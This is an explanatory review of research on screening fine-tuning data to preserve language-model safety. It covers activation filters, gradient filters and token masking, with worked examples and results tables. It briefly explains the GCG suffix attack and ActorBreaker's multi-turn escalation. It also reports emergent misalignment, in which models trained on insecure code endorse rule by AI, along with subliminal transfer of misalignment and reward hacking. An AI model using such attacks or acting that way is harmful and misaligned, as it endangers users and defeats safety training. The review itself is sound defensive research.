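DataShield is based on an account of what ordinary fine-tuning changes. A model could start answering harmful requests because it no longer represents them as harmful, or because it has become more likely to comply with any request. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations, so a model under attack can still represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

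In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same split in Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning it on harmless data. The model's activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the projection onto a compliance direction had risen much more than the projection onto a harmfulness direction. They concluded that the damage comes mainly from increased compliance, and built their filter to estimate how much each example adds to compliance.

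The compliance direction comes from 100 of the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. At every layer, Zhang and colleagues average the activations over the tokens of each response, then subtract the average refusal from the average harmful answer. To choose a layer, they calculate a Compliance-Aware Score:

CAS = variation between the groups / (variation between the groups + variation within them)

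CAS measures both kinds of variation along the compliance direction. Suppose two harmful answers have projections of 4 and 6 at one layer, and two refusals have −6 and −4. The group averages are 5 and −5, and the overall average is 0. The variation between groups is 4 × 5² = 100, because each of the four points belongs to a group whose average is 5 away from the overall average. The variation within groups is 4 × 1² = 4, because each point is 1 away from its own group's average. CAS is 100/104, or 0.96. At a layer where the projections are 1 and 9 for the harmful answers and −9 and −1 for the refusals, the group averages are the same, but the variation within groups rises to 64 and CAS falls to 100/164, or 0.61. CAS was highest at layer 14 in both Llama models and at layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B.

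DataShield then ranks examples by how far the training response lies from the model's own response along the compliance direction v:

shift(z) = (average activation of training response − average activation of model's own response) · v

Generating the model's own response to every prompt would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues use the activation at the prompt's last token instead. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, harmful answers average (5, 1), and refusals average (2, −3). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). For a long answer to a parenting question, suppose the response's activations average (4, 2) and the activation at the last prompt token is (1, 0.5). Their projections onto v are 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the shift is 3.0. A one-line factual answer with projections of 1.2 and 1.1 has a shift of 0.1,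 so the filter would remove the parenting answer first.

Zhang and colleagues support the substitution by reporting a correlation above 0.9 between these shifts and GPT-4's compliance ratings. They compared averages for whole datasets, which included plain acceptances and plain refusals, so the correlation doesn't establish that the shortcut ranks individual examples well.

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors uses nearly the same calculation for character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, researchers compute a direction for the trait as a difference between average activations, then flag the training examples whose activations differ most from the base model's along that direction. This screen can catch examples that language-model content filters miss. DataShield in effect applies the same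 screen with compliance as the trait. Instead of removing data, developers can also add the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model itself has to shift less in that direction to fit the examples.

### What DataShield's filtered data did

Zhang and colleagues trained adapters on the 1,000 examples with the largest or smallest shifts, and ran LARF in the same way. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, again as judged by Llama Guard. The last two columns give the rates for the highest- and lowest-ranked sets.

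| Model and task data | Before fine-tuning | Random 1,000 | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 3.5% | 18.5% | 32.0% / 1.0% | 51.5% / 1.0% |
| Llama3-8B, Dolly | 3.5% | 20.0% | 86.0% / 3.5% | 86.5% / 0.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 14.0% | 30.0% / 0.0% | 32.0% / 0.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, Dolly | 9.5% | 13.0% | 77.0% / 2.5% | 85.0% / 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 6.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 0.5% |
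| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 6.5% | 10.5% | 78.5% / 9.5% | 88.0% / 8.5% |

Both methods found very damaging and nearly harmless sets in every case. DataShield was usually somewhat better at finding the damaging ones, but small differences here are weak evidence because results for random examples varied widely between studies. For Llama-3.1-8B, random Dolly examples gave a rate of 13.0 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' study and 51.0 per cent in Li and colleagues' study, on the same benchmark with the same judge.

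Removing the top fifth of a dataset is a more practical test, and the protection was less complete. Fine-tuning on 10,000 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's HarmBench rate from 9.5 to 47.5 per cent. Removing 2,000 of them reduced it to 18.0 per cent with LARF and 14.5 with DataShield. With Dolly, the rate was 80.0 per cent without filtering, 52.0 with LARF and 37.5 with DataShield. A developer could have achieved a lower rate by training on 1,000 random Dolly examples, if that was enough for the task. The Dolly results for the other two models are less reliable, because some of the same rates are listed for both.

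Length may explain part of the success of both filters. In Li and colleagues' analysis of Dolly with Llama-3-8B, the highest-ranked responses averaged 320 tokens and the lowest-ranked 14, so two sets of 1,000 examples contained very different amounts of training text. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. Their high-ranked examples were mostly brainstorming and open questions, and the low-ranked ones were mostly classification and extracting facts from a passage. Wang and colleagues had found very short responses nearly harmless, so a filter that removed long responses might do fairly well, but neither LARF nor DataShield was compared with one.

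### Whether one direction is enough

LARF and DataShield both reduce safety to a single contrast between two averages. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) challenges this simplification, having found cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or ability.

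These results are about controlling a model, and a single direction might still rank data well enough. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with a method called *DataShield*, which is unrelated to the other method of that name. They describe safe and harmful references with 16 directions each, and score an example by the share of its activation's squared length in the harmful directions minus the share in the safe ones. For example, shares of 40 and 25 per cent give a score of 0.15. They average these scores over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, none of which is the model to be fine-tuned.

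They removed a fifth of Dolly by this score and by a simpler one based on the difference between two averages. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI, judged by GPT-4o.

| Model fine-tuned | No filtering | Gap between averages | 16 directions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3-medium | 64.5% | 28.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.2% | 18.1% | 5.5% |

The gap between averages captured much of the risk, and the additional directions captured more. By contrast, SAFT's accuracy fell as Choi and colleagues added directions, from 0.69 with one to 0.58 with 16, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is probably because SAFT takes its directions from unlabelled data, so the later ones may have little to do with harm. Wu and colleagues take theirs from labelled examples, but using too many made their results worse as well.

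### Which layer to read

He et al. use activations from the last layer, but later work favours the middle layers. SAFT's detection worked best around layer 15 of Llama-2's 32. LARF and DataShield choose layers by quite different tests, but their choices were adjacent in all three models: 13 and 14 in the two Llamas, and 18 and 19 in Qwen. They may be using the same activations under different numbering schemes, since LARF counts layers from zero and uses the output of the layer it selects. Wu et al. use the three most sensitive layers in each model because they doubt that one layer holds all the relevant information.

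Both LARF and DataShield choose the layer before they see any task data, so the same choice has to work for every dataset. Li and colleagues tested this by selecting Alpaca examples with each layer of Llama-3-8B from 11 to 31, and the examples selected with layer 13 did the most damage on all three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues compared layers on Dolly and also found that their chosen ones worked well. These results are good evidence for general instruction data but weaker evidence for specialist data. LARF's tiny gains on mathematics could mean that the data did little damage or that layer 13 was a poor choice for finding the damaging examples.

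### Whether less compliance means more safety

After fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked sets, models often refused a larger share of harmful requests than before. DataShield's lowest-ranked Alpaca examples reduced Llama-3-8B's attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 12.75 to 1.5 per cent. That may be a real improvement, or the model may have become less willing to answer requests of any kind. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal after fine-tuning, so we can't tell which from their results.

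LARF may cause some over-refusal. It selects its layer by how strongly the layer affects refusals of harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* found that pushing models along different refusal directions always led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Filtering data is a gentler intervention than changing activations directly, but it aims at a similar change.

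For DataShield, Zhang and colleagues defined compliance as how accurately and fully a response followed the user's instructions, as rated by GPT-4. Most developers want fine-tuning to improve this, so a filter that removes the most compliant examples could remove some of the most useful ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test task performance. LARF's accuracy tests covered code, medical questions and mathematics, and would probably miss a loss of skill in brainstorming or open-ended advice.

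Wu and colleagues tested general helpfulness using GPT-4o's preferences on SlimOrca prompts. Their filter lowered the average win rate from 68.1 to 67.7 per cent, which suggests little loss. The drop was 0.4 or 0.5 points in all eight combinations of model and dataset, which is surprisingly even for separate training runs. A win rate on ordinary prompts is also weak evidence of how the models handle harmless prompts that look suspicious, which would need a test such as XSTest.

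### Running costs compared with gradient methods

Filtering by activations takes much less processor time than filtering by gradients, according to the papers' own timings. The table converts these timings to processor-hours, the running time multiplied by the number of graphics processors.

| Scoring task | LARF | DataShield | Gradient score of He and colleagues | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B, A100 (Li and colleagues) | 0.5 | not run | 12 | 48 |
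| 10,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-3-8B, L40 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 80 |

The gradient score took over 20 times as long as LARF in both tests, and seven times as long as DataShield. LARF was three times faster than DataShield in Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, although they criticise the amount of computation its layer search requires. The search involves about 9,000 responses of at most 32 tokens, and developers need to run it only once per model.

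Scoring with smaller models saves time when the model to be fine-tuned is large. Wu and colleagues used their three smaller models to filter about 14,000 Dolly examples for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 in 64 minutes. LARF took 133 minutes and the gradient score took 503.

An activation filter can save more compute than it uses. Scoring 10,000 examples takes 10,000 forward passes. Removing 2,000 of them saves the equivalent of 6,000 forward passes in each epoch of training, so the filter saves compute overall if training runs for two or more epochs. The saving may be larger, since the examples these filters remove tend to be the longest.

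## Removing a fifth of a million-example dataset by gradient

Gradients estimate the effect of training on an example more directly than activations do, but computing them for a large dataset has usually taken too much processor time. Reddy and colleagues developed a scoring method, SimpleLoRIF, that is efficient enough to score the whole Tülu 3 mixture of nearly a million examples. They removed the fifth whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses and named the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

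### Compressing a gradient to 64 numbers

A language model is a stack of blocks, each containing several weight matrices. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and 3,072 columns, the gradient of one training example has about 3.1 million entries, far too many to store for a million examples. SimpleLoRIF compresses each gradient in two steps taken from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), a method for tracing a model's outputs to its training data.

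For each token t, the backward pass provides the input to the weight matrix, xₜ, and the gradient of the loss at its output, δₜ. The full gradient is the sum of the products δₜxₜᵀ over all tokens. The first step multiplies each of these vectors by a fixed random matrix that reduces it to 32 numbers, so the program never has to build the full gradient:

M = Σₜ (P_outᵀ δₜ)(P_inᵀ xₜ)ᵀ

M is a 32 by 32 matrix with 1,024 entries. As with the projection in LESS, two examples with similar gradients usually have similar compressed matrices.

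The second step approximates M with the matrix uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of 32 numbers and the entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. This rank-1 factorisation requires storing 64 numbers instead of 1,024. For 28 weight matrices and a million examples, at four bytes per number, storage falls from about 115 gigabytes to about 7.

The similarity of two examples is then

s = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

where the sum runs over the weight matrices. This equals the inner product of the two 32 by 32 approximations, without the need to rebuild them. Suppose the lists have only two numbers each, with u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) for one example and u′ = (2, 1) and v′ = (1, −1) for the other. The rebuilt matrices are:

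| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First example, row 1 | 3 | 1 |
| First example, row 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second example, row 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Second example, row 2 | 1 | −1 |

Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−2) + 6 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 8. The short way gives u · u′ = 4 and v · v′ = 2, and 4 × 2 is also 8.

The factorisation itself loses information because a real gradient adds up contributions from many tokens and is rarely an exact product of two lists. For example, a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere keeps the 3 but loses the 1. In tests on the small model GPT-2, Li, Le and colleagues found that this crude approximation still traced outputs reasonably well. For a given amount of storage, a larger projection improved accuracy more than a finer factorisation.

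LoRIF also corrects each score for curvature, which reduces the influence of directions in which many training examples have large gradients. Reddy and colleagues omit this correction because they only need to rank examples, but it can change the ranking. Suppose the target gradient is (2, 1) and two candidates have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their inner products with the target are 2 and 1. If the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the corrected scores are 0.2 and 1, so the second candidate now ranks higher.

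Computing gradients for only the last four blocks saves the most time. The backward pass starts at the top of the model, so it can stop after four blocks, although the forward pass still has to run through every block. Reddy and colleagues chose four by testing how well gradients predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little. Nobody checked whether four blocks are also enough for refusals, and LARF and DataShield found their most useful activations near the middle of the model.

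### Scoring Tülu 3

Reddy and colleagues scored the examples with Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model than any they later fine-tuned. Scoring all 939,343 examples took 61 minutes on eight H100 processors, or about 8 processor-hours. By comparison, the gradient score of He and colleagues took 12 processor-hours on older A100s for the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, with an 8-billion-parameter model.

The reference set was 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public collection of prompts and safety-labeled responses. Reddy and colleagues grouped these responses into clusters by gradient and scored each training example against the nearest cluster. Averaging over the whole reference set could hide an example's resemblance to a single cluster. An example with a similarity of 0.6 to a cluster about fraud and no similarity to nine other clusters of equal size would average only 0.06.

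They removed the 20 per cent of examples with the highest scores, about 188,000, and fine-tuned four models on the rest. For comparison, they also trained on the full mixture and on three other versions, each with 20 per cent removed. They removed random examples from the first, those that Qwen3-8B had rated least safe from their text from the second, and those ranked highest by He and colleagues' two-sided score, with references from SafeRLHF, from the third.

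### Attack success, skills and over-refusal

Reddy and colleagues attacked each model in two ways, using harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to comply. ActorBreaker starts a conversation with harmless questions about people, organisations or objects connected with the harmful goal, then moves towards the goal over several turns. An attack counted as successful if a safety classifier labelled any response unsafe.

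The table shows the success rates for GCG and then ActorBreaker, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tülu 3 | 47.7% / 43.0% | 38.0% / 42.7% | 48.3% / 47.0% | 11.7% / 41.7% |
| Random 80% | 52.0% / 41.7% | 40.0% / 43.3% | 48.0% / 46.0% | 9.7% / 43.7% |
| Model judge | 47.3% / 39.7% | 39.0% / 41.7% | 46.3% / 45.7% | 8.7% / 43.3% |
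| He and colleagues' score | 46.3% / 42.0% | 35.3% / 43.3% | 49.0% / 46.7% | 9.3% / 41.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% / 36.3% | 30.3% / 39.7% | 41.3% / 43.3% | 7.0% / 37.7% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every column. Reddy and colleagues report a relative reduction of "up to 22%" in GCG success. Qwen's rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, or 22 per cent of its original value, and the rates for the small Llama and Olmo models fell by 7.7 and 7.0 points. These drops are several times the standard errors, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain them.

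The evidence is weaker for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its GCG rate fell by 4.7 points, but random removal lowered it by 2.0, and the model judge came within 1.7 points of SafeTulu. Reddy and colleagues did not test SafeTulu on a larger model, and the other three models have fewer than 2 billion parameters. All six researchers are affiliated with DatologyAI, a data-curation company with a commercial interest in showing that filtering works.

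Most attacks that succeeded without filtering still succeeded with it, as Guo and colleagues also found in their smaller experiment with Alpaca. Reddy and colleagues' tables have no figures for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the models' vulnerability came from Tülu 3.

Filtering did not reduce the models' skills. The next table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics, coding and medicine, followed by the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused.

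| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tülu 3 | 33.0 / 65.3% | 25.2 / 70.9% | 22.1 / 49.5% | 50.9 / 68.6% |
| Random 80% | 36.5 / 69.7% | 25.3 / 61.6% | 21.5 / 47.7% | 51.2 / 63.8% |
| SafeTulu | 37.8 / 65.1% | 25.3 / 67.1% | 22.2 / 51.1% | 51.3 / 66.5% |

Much of Qwen's apparent gain of almost 5 points in skill is due to a weak baseline. Its scores after training on the full mixture varied widely between runs, and removing examples at random produced most of the same improvement. The other models scored nearly the same whether trained on SafeTulu or the full mixture.

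Over-refusal hardly changed either, but all these models refused about 50 to 70 per cent of the harmless prompts. Three models over-refused more with SafeTulu than with random removal, and one over-refused less.

### How much to remove

Reddy and colleagues also varied the share of data removed before training Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows its GCG success rate.

| Share removed | Model judge | Gradient filter |
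|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Removing 40 per cent of the examples by gradient cancelled the entire benefit. Reddy and colleagues think that beyond a certain point both filters have no damaging examples left to remove and start removing data that supports safety. The best share to remove could be quite different for another dataset, and a developer would have to train several models to find it.

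The table also shows that the main comparison put the judge at a disadvantage. With 10 per cent of the data removed, its rate was only 1.3 points above the gradient filter's, within the margin of error. At 20 per cent, it may have been removing many examples at random. The judge rated each example from 0 to 5, and a random draw settled ties at the cutoff. It removed between 15.4 and 15.7 per cent of each of seven subsets covering mathematics, code, science and tables. Such even shares would be expected if only about 5 per cent of the mixture had a clearly worse rating and a random draw from the rest filled the quota. Reddy and colleagues instead take them as a sign that the judge reacts to surface content. Comparing each filter at its best setting is fairer, and gives 35.0 per cent for the judge and 30.3 per cent for gradients.

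### What the gradient filter removed

The gradient filter removed very different shares of similar-looking subsets. It took 7.9 per cent of NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems, but 19.4 per cent of another set based on GSM8K. Within subsets, it tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function and arithmetic word problems, and to keep problems that needed algebra or calculus. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may reinforce a habit of complying immediately, but they stress that they have not shown that any of these features cause damage.

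They also suggest that failed code execution is a neglected source of safety problems, because NuminaMath examples containing Python error messages were 1.71 times as likely to be removed as the average NuminaMath example. However, the filter removed only 7.9 per cent of NuminaMath, so it removed about 13.5 per cent of the examples with error messages, compared with a fifth of the whole mixture.

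Removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the 11 main subsets, so length doesn't explain the selection. LARF and DataShield, by contrast, mostly ranked long responses as the most dangerous. The methods therefore differ in which data they identify as risky, even though each reduced attack success in its own tests.

More surprisingly, the filter removed about 40 per cent of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two collections that Tülu 3 includes to teach safe behaviour. One removed example was a request to trade illegal pornography, answered with a short refusal. Its gradient may resemble those of unsafe responses because the subject is similar. He et al. had added safe references to their score to correct this kind of error, but SafeTulu uses none.

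Attack success fell despite these losses. The score from He and colleagues did worse in the same experiment, so adding safe references would not necessarily improve SafeTulu. A simpler change would be to exempt the safety collections from removal. Reddy and colleagues' released tool lets users filter only chosen subsets, but they did not test this change.

### Emergent misalignment and insecure code

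Besides openly harmless lists and sums, filters that read text have difficulty with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write code with security flaws. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that such a model can endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny, although its training data was only code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

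Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients can link the code to the later behaviour. They took a Qwen model and a Mistral model that had already become misaligned through insecure code, and collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by its gradient's average similarity to the gradients of the harmful answers.

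The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, meaning that a random insecure example outranked a random secure one about 60 per cent of the time with Qwen and 87 per cent with Mistral. The Mistral result is strong, given that the two kinds of code look much alike and the harmful answers contained no code.

The controls matter more for filtering, because a developer who wants to screen data before training has only the original model. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the test with the original models, before any training on insecure code, the AUC was near chance, at 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. Among five sizes of the original Qwen coding model, the highest AUC was 0.590, for the 14-billion-parameter version. The 0.5-billion-parameter version, close in size to the model that scored SafeTulu, had an AUC of 0.507. Gradients could help trace the cause after a model has gone wrong,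 but this experiment gives little reason to think that filtering by gradient would have prevented the problem.

The direction of the ranking also depended on the choice of model. The misaligned Mistral model still had an AUC of 0.832 with Qwen's harmful answers as references. The misaligned Qwen model's AUC fell to 0.247 with Mistral's answers, so the model ranked secure code as more suspicious than insecure code.

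Askin and colleagues trained models on harmful responses in one of three subjects and one of four tasks, such as giving advice or summarising. The resulting misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject, which complicates filtering by subject. If a model was trained on harmful medical advice, a developer who checked it only for bad summaries of medical texts could miss harmful advice on finance. Further training on good responses from almost any subject and task brought misalignment close to zero.

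### Subliminal learning

A careful reader could find the flaws in insecure code, but not in the text used for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the basic experiment, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Misaligned teachers can pass on their misalignment in the same way through numbers, code or written reasoning.

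A judge of content can't be expected to remove such data, because the misaligned teacher's examples contain only numbers. Activation filters may do no better. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no sign of the animal preference in a model's activations on the data, and at most a weak sign in its gradients.

In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested gradient filters on this problem, using three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and three animals for each. The simplest filter scored training examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of responses naming the animal. This filter, the closest to SimpleLoRIF, was among the weakest. It and a variant that subtracted the average score for other animals had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

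EK-FAC, a method that keeps a curvature correction, did better but was unreliable for removing whole examples. In Qwen2.5-3B, the highest-scoring 30 per cent of examples were enough to produce the full preference for dogs, and removing the highest-scoring examples sharply reduced it. The procedure worked less well for elephants, and in Olmo-3-7B it had almost no effect except with dogs.

These results make SafeTulu's omission of the curvature correction harder to justify by argument alone. They don't show that SafeTulu would have worked better with the correction, since a hidden liking for dogs is quite different from a weakened tendency to refuse. The experiment also favored the filters, because Weckbecker and colleagues knew which animal to look for and computed gradients with a model that already had the preference. A developer screening for an unknown trait would have neither advantage.

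Reading the text is still useful for ordinary data, despite subliminal learning. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used the content of training data to predict which kinds of misalignment it would cause, then removed examples on that basis. On 1,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset that had passed content moderation, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models tested, though the filter tied with an ordinary classifier on one. Removing half the data at random was the worst option for three of the models. The measure was a multiple-choice test, which may not reflect how the models behave in conversation. The filter selected examples by what they would teach a model, while the judge in the SafeTulu experiment rated something closer to whether the text was offensive.

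### Filtering by gradient size

All the gradient filters described so far need examples of the behaviour to avoid. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) filter task examples using only the size of each example's gradient. They reason that a large gradient means the aligned model would have answered very differently, so training on the example may undo part of its safety training.

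The method works on each batch during fine-tuning. It first drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average, which leaves about 68 per cent. It then calculates the gradient size of each remaining example and trains on those closest to the median, up to a fifth of the original batch. If five remaining examples had gradient sizes of 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 6.0, it would choose the one with 1.0, the median, first.

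Bach and colleagues trained three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, then the average task score, each averaged over the training stages and three runs.

| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% / 59.1 | 44.2% / 46.5 | 16.6% / 54.2 |
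| Random sample | 31.1% / 58.9 | 31.9% / 46.8 | 11.8% / 55.0 |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% / 60.9 | 18.3% / 46.4 | 6.0% / 58.1 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% / 60.1 | 13.3% / 44.5 | 3.0% / 56.3 |

The median rule reduced attack success by more than half in every model and lowered task scores by no more than 0.1 points. Choosing the smallest gradients was safer still, but task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than under the median rule. Attack success varied a lot between stages, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points for Llama under the median rule, so at some stages it was much higher than the average.

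Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size, did not have the same effect. It gave an attack success rate of 31.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the direction of the large gradients matters as well as their size. In a preliminary analysis, Bach and colleagues found that large gradients pointed slightly more towards the model's state before safety training. The difference appeared in the last layer but not in the middle ones, which gives some support to SimpleLoRIF's use of the final blocks.

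The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks for which the model would have written a longer response. In a separate test on Dolly, training Qwen2.5-7B on the fifth of examples with the largest gradients raised its attack success rate to 18.4 per cent, compared with 12.7 for a random fifth and 5.8 for the fifth nearest the median. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that training on the 1,000 shortest Dolly responses did almost no damage. The two studies used different training settings and tests, and neither study explains the disagreement.

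The method needs no safety references, so gaps in them can't affect it. But it doesn't detect harm directly, so a harmful answer with a gradient of ordinary size would stay in the dataset. It adds 51 per cent to the computation, and the main results do not include over-refusal. It seems best suited to a user with a harmless dataset and no trusted safety data, while SafeTulu's approach suits a developer who can score a large mixture once and reuse it.

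### Use by developers

Reddy and colleagues suggest that AI laboratories could screen new data with SimpleLoRIF before adding it to a training mixture, for example when they collect records of models using software tools. They present this as a possible use, not an existing practice. Weckbecker and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on filtering data for safety, but that report covers pretraining, the first and much larger stage of training, and the filter was a classifier that judged content.

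Content filtering has also failed in at least one setting close to commercial practice. Askin and colleagues cite research on production training systems in which a model exploited flaws in its training tasks to earn high scores, a behavior called reward hacking. Removing these episodes from the training data did not remove the misalignment that followed.

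## Dropping tokens instead of whole examples

A filter that discards a damaging example whole also discards any useful material in it. An example's training loss is a sum with one term for each token of the response, so a developer can instead leave out individual terms and train on the rest. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* does this with a method called TOSS, on the view that particular tokens cause the damage to safety. The idea began as a way to improve quality. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) argue in *Token Cleaning* that even good examples contain phrases that are redundant or harmful to the task.

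### Where predictions become less safe

The researchers behind TOSS fine-tuned a model on a mixture of useful and harmful examples. They then compared its predictions with those of the safe model it had started from and those of a model they had deliberately made unsafe. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ:

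shift = KL(fine-tuned model, safe model) − KL(fine-tuned model, unsafe model)

If the first divergence is 2.0 at some token and the second is 0.5, the shift is 1.5, so the fine-tuned model's predictions are now closer to the unsafe model's. The largest shifts came at the first few tokens, where compliant openings replaced refusals. Some later tokens also had large shifts, including "crime" and others with no obvious link to harm.

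Simply leaving the first five tokens of every response out of the loss improved safety on HEx-PHI but lowered performance on SlimOrca, probably because short responses often begin with the answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

The comparison shows where predictions changed, but not which training tokens changed them. Every token's loss updates the same parameters, so training on the twentieth token of a response can change how the model begins its next response. Dropping tokens from training and testing the resulting model gives more direct evidence of their effect.

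### Scoring a token with two reference models

TOSS trains two reference models from the aligned model, both with low-rank adapters. The safety-degraded model learns from harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and the utility-oriented model learns from good examples of the task. Each model then computes the loss of every response token in the task data. The score is the difference:

score = loss under utility-oriented model − loss under safety-degraded model

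A score of 1.6 means the token is about five times as probable under the safety-degraded model. Suppose a user asks how to open a stuck jar and the training response is "Sure, run hot water over the lid, then force it open." The table gives invented losses for seven of the words, treating each as one token.

| Token | Utility-oriented loss | Safety-degraded loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
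| run | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| hot | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| water | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| lid | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| force | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| open | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With a cutoff of 1.0, TOSS masks "Sure" and "force" by setting their loss terms to zero. The model still learns from the advice about hot water. A filter that averaged the scores would give the whole response 0.3 and either keep or discard all of it.

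The score needs both models. "Water" has a low loss under the safety-degraded model only because it is easy to predict after "hot", and the utility-oriented model corrects for that. Scoring tokens with the safety-degraded model alone improved safety but sharply reduced task performance, while using the utility-oriented model alone improved task performance but not safety.

TOSS ranks all the response tokens in the dataset together and normally drops the top 10 per cent. Harmful examples lose a much larger share of their tokens than benign ones, many of which lose almost none. Dropping 10 per cent of each response instead produced a much less safe model, because it left most of each harmful response in place. As the researchers dropped a larger share of all response tokens, safety kept improving, while task performance rose and then fell.

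### TOSS-Pro

TOSS depends heavily on its safety-degraded model. The researchers trained three versions of that model for Llama-2-7b-Chat and measured win rates as Shen and colleagues had done for SEAL, with GPT-4o as the judge. With the version trained on 1,300 harmful examples, TOSS had a win rate of about 69 per cent on HEx-PHI. The rate fell to 56 per cent with 1,000 examples and to 44 per cent with 500, which is worse than not filtering.

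TOSS-Pro improves this reference model in rounds:

1. Score every token in the task data with the current pair of reference models.
2. Work down from the highest-scoring token, collecting the example that contains each one, until there are k different examples.
3. Add those examples to the harmful set and train the safety-degraded model further.
4. Repeat, then use the final model to choose which tokens to mask.

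After two rounds, the HEx-PHI win rate was about 74 per cent with each of the three starting models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate rose from 87.5 to 91.1 per cent after one round and to 93.8 after two. Adding random examples instead brought no improvement, so the gain depended on which examples were added.

TOSS-Pro takes the new training examples for the safety-degraded model from the user's own dataset, which in these experiments contained thousands of harmful examples. If the dataset were harmless, TOSS-Pro would still add the k highest-scoring examples to the harmful set. The safety-degraded model might then learn to favour an ordinary style of writing, and TOSS-Pro would mask useful tokens in that style.

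### Results against SEAL

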